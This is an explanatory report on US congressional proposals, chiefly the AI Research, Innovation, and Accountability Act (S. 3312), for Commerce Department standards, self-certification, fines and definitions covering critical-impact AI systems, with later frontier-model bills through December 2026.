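# Testing and certifying critical-impact AI: US proposals for enforceable standards set by the Commerce Department

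## What have US lawmakers proposed?

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed that the Department of Commerce set binding test standards for the riskiest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and that companies certify that they meet them. The term "critical-impact" comes from the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), which classifies AI systems by what people use them for. A Senate committee approved the bill in 2024, but it lapsed without a full Senate vote. Bills from 2026 would also put an AI regulator in Commerce, but they cover frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and which each bill defines differently. None of these proposals has become law.

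### Standards, and how a company shows that it meets one

A technical standard is a written specification for a product or process, usually with a method for testing whether an item meets it. The US standard for baby cribs, for example, limits the gap between slats to 2⅜ inches and describes how laboratories measure it, both at rest and under load.

Companies follow a voluntary standard because it suits them. Laptop makers adopt the Wi-Fi standard because customers want machines that connect, and no official punishes a firm that declines. An enforceable standard is backed by law, so a company that sells cribs with wider gaps than the standard allows faces a recall and a fine. A legislature or agency can make a voluntary standard enforceable by writing it into a binding rule. The best-known federal document on AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary.

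Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that a product meets a standard. The three common kinds differ in who vouches for the product.

- The maker's own declaration. An American carmaker tests its vehicles against the federal safety standards and fixes a label to the door frame to certify that they comply. No agency approves the car before it goes on sale, though the government can test it later and order a recall.
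- An outside certificate. A private laboratory such as UL tests samples of a toaster, inspects the factory and then lets the manufacturer print the laboratory's mark on the product.
- Government approval. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the trial data for a new prescription drug, and the company may not sell the drug until the agency agrees.

All three have counterparts in the debate over AI. S. 3312 relied on self-certification, the method carmakers use, in which a company declares that it meets the standard and is liable if the declaration is false. Several later proposals rely on an independent verification organization, a private body that the government approves to check AI developers against a standard. Under pre-release approval, a developer could not release a model until an authority had agreed, somewhat as with a new drug. Self-certification is quick and needs few officials,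 but its effectiveness depends on the penalty for a false declaration. Pre-release approval provides a check before any harm occurs, but it causes delay and gives a good deal of power to whoever grants it.

Under S. 3312, a company would certify that its system had passed testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which the bill treats as a package. TEVV covers specifications of how a system performs in realistic conditions, methods for measuring robustness, quality standards for data, and requirements for fitting the system into a working environment. It also includes tools for monitoring behavior and tracking incidents, and processes for redress. Some of this work can happen only once the system is in use, so TEVV is broader than a laboratory test before sale.

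S. 3312 distinguished between developers, which build the underlying model, and deployers, which use or operate an AI system for themselves or for others. If an electric utility runs part of its grid with software built on another firm's model, the utility is the deployer and the other firm is the developer. The bill placed its main duties on deployers, and it called a nongovernmental deployer of a critical-impact system a "critical-impact AI organization".

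### The Commerce Department and its agencies

The Department of Commerce is the cabinet department for trade and industry, and its responsibilities include patents, the census and weather forecasts. The parts of the department relevant to these proposals have quite different powers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and standards but has no general power to regulate. Companies use its work mostly because they find it useful. S. 3312 would have given much of the technical work to NIST's director and enforcement power to the Secretary of Commerce.

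The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the NIST unit that tests AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present form, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Several bills would establish it by statute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls. For instance, it decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced AI chips, and it can investigate and fine companies that break the rules. It is the only one of the three agencies with experience policing private firms.

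### The history of S. 3312

John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the bill on 15 November 2023. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) lists five other sponsors: Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia. The six sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

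The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) covered more than certification. Its first title, on research, called for NIST to study how to prove where online content came from and how to detect anomalous behavior in AI systems. The second title, on accountability, required online platforms to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content. It also provided for recommendations to federal agencies on managing AI risk and for a consumer education effort.

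The center of that second title was a pair of tiers:

- High-impact systems decide a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance, and their deployers would have filed a report with the Secretary of Commerce before putting them to use and every year afterwards.
- Critical-impact systems serve in biometric identification without consent, the running of critical infrastructure, or criminal justice, in a way that puts safety or constitutional rights at significant risk, and their deployers would have had to certify compliance with TEVV standards.

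Systems that only the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency uses fell outside both tiers.

The committee amended and approved the bill in July 2024. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, formally reported the bill to the full Senate on 18 December 2024. By then Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had signed on, which kept the sponsors evenly split between the parties.

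The committee replaced the bill's entire text. The amended *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) kept the two tiers but changed much of the detail. It added access to government services to the high-impact list. A company that substantially modified a system or trained it on new data now counted as a deployer, even if another firm had built the original, so it could not use that fact to argue that the duties belonged to someone else. Developers of high-impact systems would have to give their deployers specified information, including the model's size and architecture, an overview of its training data and its known limitations.

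The yearly report on high-impact systems also changed. In 2023 the sponsors asked mostly for facts about the system, such as its purpose, its input data and the testing done before each deployment. The 2024 version focused more on how the deployer manages its AI risks, such as how it maps, measures and prioritizes them. A large company may find such a report easier to write, but Commerce would learn less directly from it whether a particular system works.

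Thune and Klobuchar's bill expired because it had not passed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, sixteen days after the committee's report. They had not reintroduced it by late September 2026, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026).

### Later proposals, by date

Lawmakers continued to turn to the Commerce Department after 2023. At first they mainly looked to it for voluntary standards, but most of the 2026 proposals would place a regulator for frontier models within the department.

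- April 2024: The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Cantwell and three colleagues of both parties, would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law and had it develop voluntary standards.
- July 2024: Hickenlooper and Capito, both sponsors of S. 3312, proposed in the VET AI Act that NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems.
- 19 December 2024: A day after the committee reported S. 3312, five other senators filed the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which, as MeriTalk reported, called for an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce to guard frontier models against misuse by foreign adversaries.
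- June 2026: The House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) recounts.
- June 2026: A broader draft, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* summarizes, paired a permanent CAISI issuing voluntary guidelines with binding duties for the largest frontier developers.
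- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules and license independent verification organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).
- September 2026: Senators discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a Senate aide and a lobbyist said in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
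- October 2026: Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, set out six principles for legislation and executive action in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the recent bills listed here. It has sponsors from both parties and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry.

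Despite bipartisan sponsorship, lawmakers still disagree about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Many companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, but some members of Congress see state AI laws as protection that a weak federal statute would remove. During discussion of the broader June draft, Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported.

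### Where things stand in December 2026

No federal law requires anyone to certify an AI system against a Commerce standard. Thune, the bill's original sponsor, is now Senate majority leader and controls which bills reach the floor. When asked about frontier models in September, he said "guardrails there make sense to me" but urged a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was less enthusiastic. He said Congress "may need to do something" but pointed to existing guardrails and corporate responsibility.

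President Trump has called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. After speaking with him privately, Thune told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" and would rather have companies find ways to secure their systems than have Congress or the administration do it. That is an ally's interpretation of a private conversation, and Trump's public statements suggest a firmer position.

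The bill that Thune and Klobuchar now want to introduce differs somewhat from S. 3312, which they wrote in 2023. According to Kight and colleagues, the new bill would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight, whereas S. 3312 did not define a frontier model.

Thune told Kight that two disputes have held up the new version. The current language lets companies opt into testing before deployment, but Democrats want to make it mandatory. Cantwell also wants Commerce to have authority to write AI rules, which Thune fears would give the executive branch too much power. His concern is in tension with his earlier bill, S. 3312, which would have had Commerce set binding standards for critical-impact systems.

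In mid-September Thune said he was working with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, to reintroduce the bill "hopefully soon", Kight and colleagues reported. By the end of the month the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and both acknowledged that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found the same lack of consensus two weeks earlier.

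The election then changed who will negotiate. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and take over in January 2027. Thune will lose control of the Senate floor. The committee chair goes by custom to the majority's senior member, so Cantwell, the senator asking for Commerce rulemaking, is in line for the post.

In December the AI bills were still in committee, and attention had moved to the next Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two House Democrats and a Republican are forming a caucus on AI safety. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of respondents wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told the magazine that she saw bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly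 including mandatory independent testing.

Even with such broad support, a certification law would need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. According to NPR, he said in an interview published the day before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

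## How would certification and penalties work?

No company has filed an AI certificate with the Commerce Department, so the text of S. 3312 is the best guide to how the process would run. Section 206 covers the company's own risk assessment, section 207 covers the standards and the certificate, and section 208 covers enforcement. The text reported in the Senate in December 2024 keeps the structure of the text introduced in November 2023 but changes many details, including how Commerce would calculate a fine.

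Much of the AI bill's wording predates the debate over AI. Its clauses on standards, exemptions and certificates closely resemble those in the federal vehicle safety law, and its fine resembles the one in the export-control law that Commerce already enforces. The bill lacks some of the provisions that make those two laws effective.

### The risk assessment

A company would have to assess a critical-impact system at least 30 days before deploying it or making it available to the public. The 2023 text required this only for systems made available to the public. That would have excluded many critical-impact systems, such as a utility's grid controller, so the committee added the word "deployed" to cover them.

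The assessment covers the company's policies for managing AI risk, the system's structure and capabilities, the methods for measuring its risks, and the resources for dealing with them. These subjects roughly match the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. For each subject, the company describes what it is doing through a documented process of testing and checking (TEVV). The company decides how much risk management it needs according to its own risk tolerance, so two utilities with identical controllers could file different assessments and both comply. The committee also removed "fair with harmful bias managed" from the list of traits that make AI trustworthy, and added protection of constitutional rights and compliance with federal law.

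The company must update the assessment at least every two years while the system remains in use. If it has made no significant changes, it may simply record that. It must still give aggregate results, as far as practicable, if the system has performed very differently from what it expected in the last assessment.

The company would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to send Commerce a report outlining it, in a format that the Secretary sets. The assessment must be finished at least 30 days before launch, so the report could arrive after the system is in use. Suppose a utility plans to switch on a new controller on 1 June 2027. If it finishes its assessment on 2 May, the last day allowed, its report is not due until 31 July. Commerce might first read about the controller's risks two months after the controller began running part of the grid.

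The Secretary of Commerce may not prohibit a company from making a system available to the public because of the report or any follow-up information, even if the report is alarming. The committee added "deployed" to the assessment duty but not to this clause, so on a literal reading the clause protects only public releases. The omission probably matters little, since nothing else in section 206 lets Commerce block a private deployment.

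The bill also limits what Commerce can learn. Section 206 does not require a company to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, and it does not permit the Secretary to disclose them. Regulatory laws commonly protect against leaks from the government, but a company could also use this clause to withhold information from Commerce itself, and many firms regard test results and training data as confidential. The committee narrowed the protection slightly. The 2023 text covered anything "relating to" a trade secret, while the 2024 text covers only trade secrets and confidential business information themselves.

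The company's duty to answer the Secretary's questions is also temporary. For each subject, it ends on the day a relevant standard is issued. A new standard normally cannot take effect for another 180 days, so in the meantime Commerce could have neither the right to ask nor a standard to enforce. The relevant standard may also come from another federal agency or, if the Secretary considers it appropriate, from a private standards organization. Private standards are usually voluntary, so by accepting one, a Secretary could end the duty to answer without replacing it with another legal duty.

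### From an advisory committee to a binding standard

Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would set up an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and nonprofit organizations. The 2024 text reserves places for AI companies, "enabling technology" companies, universities and consumer groups, and adds places for labor organizations in the technology sector. The Secretary must submit every proposed standard to the committee before finalizing it. The committee reviews the standard and recommends by consensus whether to issue, change or revoke it, but the Secretary does not have to follow its advice. The bill sets no deadline for the review, so a divided committee could delay the process.

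Within a year, the Secretary must also write a three-year certification plan. It explains how Commerce will gather information about testing, which standards it expects to propose, and in what order. The 2024 version adds a way to determine whether companies comply. Commerce may not issue any standard until the Secretary has sent the plan to the advisory committee and Congress.

The bill is ambiguous about whether Commerce must issue standards. Under Section 207, the Secretary "shall issue" them, but the plan must include a process for considering whether particular standards are appropriate, necessary or duplicative of international ones. The bill sets no deadline for the first standard. A reluctant Secretary could deliver the plan on time and then spend years on the standards, and an advocacy group that sued over the delay could not cite a missed deadline.

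Each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safe, secure and transparent operation, and use objective terms. It must also include a way to gather public comments and update the standard at least every two years. Commerce must invite comments before issuing a standard, too. The 2023 text required only an opportunity to comment, while the 2024 text refers to section 553 of title 5, the general procedure for federal rules. Under that procedure, an agency must consider the main comments and explain its decision, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency does not.

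The committee also loosened the link between Commerce's standards and private ones. In 2023 the sponsors wanted them to align and interoperate with existing nongovernmental standards. The amended bill requires only that Commerce's standards "not unintentionally contradict" those standards. Commerce could therefore deliberately set a stricter test than industry's own.

A standard takes effect between 180 days and one year after Commerce issues it. The Secretary may choose another date for good cause and must publish the reasons.

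### A calendar for a law enacted on 1 January 2027

If Congress enacted S. 3312 on 1 January 2027 and Commerce took the full year to write its plan, the main dates would be as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law is enacted, and the duty to assess new critical-impact systems begins |
| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for the advisory committee |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the three-year plan, and the first day on which Commerce could issue a standard |
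| 30 June 2028 | Earliest normal date for that standard to take effect |
| 1 January 2029 | Latest normal date for that standard to take effect |

The first binding standard would thus take effect in mid-2028 at the earliest, unless Commerce finished the plan early or found good cause for a shorter wait. That date assumes that Commerce drafts the standard, collects public comments and consults the advisory committee while still writing the plan. The bill appears to allow this, because it prohibits only issuing a standard before the plan is ready. If Commerce began the rulemaking in January 2028 and took a year to complete it, the standard would take effect between mid-2029 and January 2030.

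Companies would have duties in the meantime because section 206 has no delayed start. A firm planning to launch a system in mid-January 2027 could not meet the deadline for its assessment, which would have been due in December 2026, before the law existed. The two-year cycle suggests that a system already in use would need its first assessment by the start of 2029.

It is less clear whether Commerce could punish a company for ignoring these early duties. Section 207 does not authorize enforcement of a requirement against a critical-impact organization before Commerce has prescribed a standard for it. Read broadly, that would leave the risk assessment without a penalty for at least a year. But the clause limits only the subsection on standards, and section 208 separately allows fines for any violation of the act. Commerce could therefore make a good argument for fining a company that skipped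 its assessment, though the company would probably contest the fine.

### What the bill takes from vehicle safety law

Vehicle standards have a similar legal framework. Under section 30111 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must consider whether a proposed standard is "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" for a particular type of vehicle. S. 3312 uses the same phrase for a particular type of AI system. Its clause on cooperating with states and other agencies is also almost identical. Both texts give a range of 180 days to one year for the effective date, with the same exception for good cause.

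The exemptions parallel those in section 30113. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily exempt an AI system from a standard if the company that deployed it applies and the public has had a chance to comment. The Secretary must find that the exemption is in the public interest and would help to develop or evaluate a feature at least as safe and secure as the standard requires. For example, a water company might want to try a new method of detecting contamination that the standard was not written to cover. A company must reapply to renew an exemption, and Commerce must publish its reasons for granting or refusing one.

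The vehicle law lets a carmaker apply for an exemption on the ground of substantial economic hardship, which S. 3312 does not. But it also limits how long an exemption lasts and how many vehicles it covers. S. 3312 calls its exemptions temporary without setting a maximum length.

Another department has used this borrowed language for decades, and courts have already interpreted it. But it fits AI less well than cars. A carmaker certifies a vehicle that it designed and built, and each copy leaves the factory in a fixed form. Under S. 3312, the deployer certifies the system, although another company may have built the underlying model and either company may change the software later.

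### The certificate

Once a standard applies, the company must certify to the Secretary that its system complies. It may not do so if it has "constructive knowledge" that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect, meaning that it would have known this had it taken reasonable care. For example, a railroad could not certify dispatching software that had just failed a required test. It also could not escape responsibility by skipping the test if a careful railroad would have run it.

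The bill's wording again follows the vehicle law. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance*, a person may not certify a vehicle if, exercising reasonable care, they have "reason to know" that the certificate is false or misleading. A carmaker gives its certificate to the distributor or dealer when it delivers the vehicle, whereas an AI company would send its certificate to Commerce. The bill does not require the company to show the certificate to customers or to people affected by the system.

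The committee removed "Self" from the 2023 heading "Self-Certification of Compliance", but companies still certify their own compliance, and the bill does not require an outside body to confirm it. Two other changes leave room for outside checks. The three-year plan must now include a mechanism for determining compliance, and Commerce may learn of violations "through other means established through TEVV standards". A future standard could perhaps require a company to support its certificate with an independent laboratory's results.

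The committee also tried to help deployers that rely on another firm's model. A developer that signs a contract or license with a critical-impact organization must give it the information required by section 206, which is largely the same information that developers of high-impact systems must give their deployers. In 2023, this duty applied to the risk assessment, but the clause on certificates did not include it. Without such information, a utility would struggle to judge whether its certificate was true.

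S. 3312 does not ban deploying an uncertified AI system, and it sets no deadline for the company to file. By contrast, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* makes it illegal to sell a new vehicle unless it meets the standards and has a certificate. Deploying an AI system without a certificate could still violate the duty to certify, but Commerce would first have to establish when the certificate was due.

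Certificates under S. 3312 would not expire, even though companies may update their AI systems every few weeks. In export-control law, *Penalties* (50 U.S.C. § 4819) treats a certification to Commerce as continuing in effect and requires whoever made it to report any important change immediately. The closest provision in S. 3312 requires a company to notify Commerce if it finds that its system no longer meets a standard. A company that retrained its model without retesting it might not find out.

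### What happens when a system falls short

When Commerce learns that a system does not comply, the Secretary must immediately notify the company and order it to fix the problem. A company that discovers a violation itself must notify Commerce "without undue delay" and fix it. In both cases, the company then has 10 days to send a report describing the fault, how it was discovered, the measures taken to fix it, and what the company has done for those affected.

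The 10-day limit applies to the report, not the repair. This is sensible for complex infrastructure, where a rushed change to a controller could cause the failure the standard was meant to prevent. But the bill does not set a final deadline for the repair or require the company to switch the system off in the meantime. The Secretary would have to decide in each case whether a repair was too slow to be sufficient.

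Enforcement under section 208 depends on that decision. The Secretary must act after discovering noncompliance and determining that the company's response is not enough to remedy it. A company that certified carelessly but then fixed its system promptly might therefore pay no fine. However, the penalty clause allows a fine "for each violation" without repeating this condition, so Commerce could argue that it may fine a company even after a repair. The more lenient reading encourages companies to report their own faults but weakens their reason to test carefully before they certify.

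### The power to investigate

The 2023 text did not explain how Commerce would discover a false certificate. In 2024 the committee added a provision letting the Secretary investigate when necessary to enforce the act or a standard, or after a third party, a deployer or a developer reported noncompliance. An engineer at a utility or a rival vendor could therefore prompt an investigation, although the bill does not protect whistleblowers.

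Commerce's enforcement power under S. 3312 would be much weaker than its power over exports. Section 4820 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the department inspect and obtain a company's records, subpoena testimony and ask a court to punish anyone who refuses. S. 3312 mentions none of these powers, and Commerce could not use them here because the export law grants them only for enforcing export controls. A company that withheld its test data might face no immediate consequence.

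Section 208 also repeats the protection for trade secrets and confidential business information, but applies it to deployers under investigation. The equivalent clause in 2023 protected developers. The change conflicts with the bill's requirement that developers tell deployers about their model's architecture, because a deployer may then be able to withhold that information from Commerce as a trade secret. The tests behind the certificate could also be confidential, and without them an investigator could hardly check whether the certificate was true.

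### How large would a fine be?

Under the 2024 text, the maximum fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product that the company deployed, whichever is greater. The 2023 text used the same formula, but with the value of the "transaction" behind the violation.

The formula comes from export control, where the U.S. Code allows a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The two laws also list the same factors for setting the amount: the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability, and the violator's record of cooperation. Commerce raises the $300,000 figure each year for inflation, and it had reached $374,474 by January 2025, according to the *Penalties* page of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau treats the formula as a maximum. S. 3312 orders the words slightly differently, so twice the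 value could be read as a minimum, but its provision for different penalty levels suggests that the sponsors wanted a maximum too.

Twice the value exceeds $300,000 only when the value is above $150,000. The table shows the maximum penalty for one violation in three cases. The third case assumes that a utility spent $3 million building its own controller.

| System | 2023 text (transaction) | 2024 text (product deployed) |
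|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition software on a $50,000 license | $300,000 | $300,000, if the license price is the product's value |
| Railroad dispatching software on a $2 million contract | $4 million | $4 million, if the contract price is the product's value |
| Controller that a utility built for itself | $300,000, as there was no sale | $6 million, if its value is the cost of building it |

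The utility's controller shows why the committee changed the wording. Export violations usually involve a shipment with a price, but a company can build and use an AI system without any sale. Under the 2023 text, the utility would have faced a much smaller maximum penalty than a competitor that bought the same controller for $3 million.

The new wording creates a different problem because the bill does not define the value of a product. For the utility, Commerce might use the cost of building the controller, the price of replacing it or the money it saves each year. If the licensed facial recognition software cost $5 million to develop, Commerce could argue that this is its value, which would raise the maximum penalty from $300,000 to $10 million. The customer would answer that it had deployed only one $50,000 copy. Commerce could define value by regulation, but until it did, companies would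 not know the maximum penalty they faced.

The bill also doesn't explain how to count violations. A utility that runs the same faulty controller at ten substations may have committed one violation or ten. The vehicle law is more precise in some cases. The U.S. Code sets a maximum penalty of $21,000 per violation per day for failing to allow or perform an act required by that law's section on inspections and records, with a limit of $105 million for a related series of violations. A daily fine gives a company a reason to act quickly, which a single $300,000 fine may not, especially if the repair would cost more than the fine.

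### Bans, and the missing fine for developers

If a company breaks the law intentionally, the Secretary may prohibit it from deploying a critical-impact system or, in the 2024 text, a high-impact one, in addition to any fine. For a utility, losing its controller could cost far more than the fine. This is the only clause in the three sections that lets Commerce take a system out of use, and it would not cover a company that certified carelessly. The bill does not limit how long the ban lasts, and it is unclear whether the ban covers only the system at issue or all of the company's systems in that tier.

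The Attorney General can also ask a federal court to stop a violation of section 207, if the Secretary refers the case. A judge could presumably order a company to stop using a system that does not meet the standard, even if the violation was unintentional. This route does not cover section 206, so the government could not use it against a company that skipped its risk assessment.

S. 3312 has no criminal penalties of its own, unlike export-control law, under which an exporter who willfully breaks the rules can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A person who knowingly filed a false AI certificate might still be prosecuted under section 1001 of title 18, the general law against false statements to the federal government. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, which is harder than proving a lack of reasonable care.

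The bill's fines and bans would apply only to deployers. In 2024 the committee added developers of critical-impact systems to the list of parties against whom the Secretary must act, but it did not add them to the clauses on fines and bans. If a developer refused to tell a utility about its model's known weaknesses, the most the government could do under the bill would be to seek a court order, because the committee also wrote the developer's disclosure duty into section 207. The utility could sue for breach of contract if its agreement covered the information.

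A developer that deploys its own model has the duties of both roles and can be fined as a deployer. The gap in the penalty clause therefore mainly affects companies that sell or license models for others to run. These companies often know the most about how a model was trained and where it fails, yet a customer that relied on their incomplete information could be the only one fined. A revised bill could close the gap by adding developers to the clause.

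### Could Commerce impose the fines without a jury?

Under S. 3312 the Secretary "may impose" a fine, and the bill does not mention a jury. A Supreme Court ruling from June 2024, a month before the committee approved the bill, casts doubt on this arrangement. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house hearings. It based the ruling on the Seventh Amendment to the Constitution, which preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", broadly the kinds of case that English courts of law once heard with juries.

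In *Jarkesy*, the Court gave most weight to the type of penalty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A civil fine punishes wrongdoing instead of restoring what someone has lost, and courts with juries traditionally imposed this kind of punishment. The justices also noted that securities fraud closely resembles ordinary fraud. A fine of twice a product's value is clearly a punishment, and a false certificate is a kind of misrepresentation, so a company could make a strong argument that *Jarkesy* applies.

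Commerce might respond that its case falls under the "public rights" exception, which lets agencies decide some matters without a jury. The exception covers historic categories such as immigration, patents and foreign commerce. The foreign commerce category may protect Commerce's export fines, but it would not protect a fine on an American utility for a controller it uses at home, even though the formula is almost the same. Commerce's better argument is that the Court has also applied the exception to new statutory duties with no equivalent in older law, as with workplace safety fines in 1977. That argument is stronger for a missed technical standard than for a false certificate, and in *Jarkesy* the Court warned against reading the exception broadly.

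S. 3312 copies part of the export law but leaves out the formal agency hearing which that law requires, along with notice, before a fine. Including the hearing would not have solved the problem, because the SEC had offered one too and the Court still found that a jury was needed.

A later case shows how Congress could write a valid penalty. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, issues fines in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies argued that they were entitled to a jury first. The Court disagreed, 8–1, because the FCC's orders did not actually oblige them to pay. Clarence Thomas, the one dissenter, accepted the majority's reading of the Seventh Amendment but wanted the companies to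 get their money back.

If a company ignores an FCC order to pay, the Justice Department has to sue, and a jury decides the case without deferring to the agency's findings. Until the government wins, the company owes no interest and faces no penalty for not paying, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against it. The SEC, by contrast, could take money from a person's wages or tax refund without a jury ever deciding whether the person had broken the law.

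S. 3312 falls between the two. Like the FCC's law, it provides for a civil lawsuit to collect a fine, but it does not guarantee a new trial or prevent Commerce from using an unpaid fine against a company. The Attorney General may sue "upon a finding of noncompliance", but the bill does not state who makes that finding. If the Secretary's finding were final, the fine would probably be unconstitutional under *Jarkesy*. A court might uphold the clause by treating the finding as preliminary and holding a full jury trial. The words "may impose" would not rule this out, since the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted similar language in the FCC's law as creating no duty to pay.

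Congress could remove the doubt with a few sentences. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could copy the FCC model or let companies move their cases from the agency to a federal court. Examples already exist in areas close to the subject of S. 3312. Under one procedure, if a hydropower operator does not pay a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission fine within 60 days, the commission can sue in a court that reviews the facts and the law afresh.

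A jury trial would make fines slower and less certain. If a utility refused to pay a $6 million fine for its faulty controller, Commerce would have to persuade the Justice Department to sue. Justice might decline because it had other priorities or thought the evidence was weak. For FCC fines, it has five years to sue. Congress could instead let Commerce bring its own lawsuits, but Commerce would need trial lawyers who understood AI testing, and a jury would still have to decide whether a system had met a technical standard.

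These limits apply to fines. Commerce itself could probably still order a company to repair a system or not to deploy it, because such orders don't demand money and courts have traditionally granted that kind of relief without a jury. The company could challenge an order in court as unfair or unsupported by evidence.

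## Which systems count as critical-impact?

Section 201 of S. 3312 defines a critical-impact system mainly by its use, and a system must meet every part of the definition. A separate definition determines which organization, if any, must certify the system.

The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote most of this. The table compares the bill Thune introduced in November 2023 with the version the committee reported in December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* (2024).

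| Part of the definition | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Use solely by the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency | The same |
| Biometrics | Collecting biometric data without consent | Collecting or analyzing it without consent |
| Infrastructure | All critical infrastructure, plus space-based infrastructure | Six listed kinds, if Homeland Security has determined that they are critical |
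| Criminal justice | Criminal justice in general | Actions of a government or its contractor |
| Link to a decision | Makes decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect | Makes a decision, or substantially replaces or facilitates human judgment |
| Risk | Significant risk to constitutional rights or safety | Significant risk to safety, or a violation of constitutional rights |

### What counts as AI, and the military exclusion

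The bill's definition of an AI system covers much more than foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In a floor speech, Senator John Thune described this part of the bill as a narrow response to the recent leap in those models (Office of Senator John Thune, 2023). The 2023 text covered any engineered system that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives and operates with some adaptability and autonomy. The 2024 text covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. That word probably excludes a relay that trips at a fixed voltage, but the definition would still cover the kind of statistical software that utilities used to forecast demand long before ChatGPT.

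The exclusion for military and intelligence use does not cover a face-search service that a contractor runs for both the Army and a city police force. But it may be broader than its wording suggests, because the bill relies on a section of the National Security Act that defines an intelligence agency as any federal department or agency involved in intelligence activities. That definition could include the whole of the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and with them much ordinary law enforcement. The 2024 section on NIST guidelines instead uses the narrower term "intelligence community", which the same act limits to listed bodies.

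In the critical-impact tier the exclusion matters mostly to contractors, because government agencies would not have to certify their systems anyway.

### Biometrics, infrastructure and criminal justice

Biometric identification includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. The 2023 text covered only the collection of biometric data. The committee added "analysis" to cover companies that search for a match in an old photograph someone else collected. Neither text defines consent, so Commerce would have to decide whether, for example, customers consent by walking past a sign on a shop's door.

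The bill doesn't define biometric identification either. The European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the EU's AI Act separated identification, which compares one person with many records, from verification, which checks that a person is who they claim to be. Without that distinction, a fingerprint lock on an office door might count as identification if employees had not agreed to it.

The infrastructure clause changed the most. In 2023 it covered the direct management and operation of all critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The sponsors added space-based infrastructure, such as satellites. The committee dropped that addition and listed six kinds of infrastructure: transportation, energy, electrical, communications, manufacturing, and the supply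 and production of water and hazardous materials. Some satellites might still count as communications infrastructure. The list omits banks, hospitals, farms and emergency services, although the federal government treats all of them as critical sectors.

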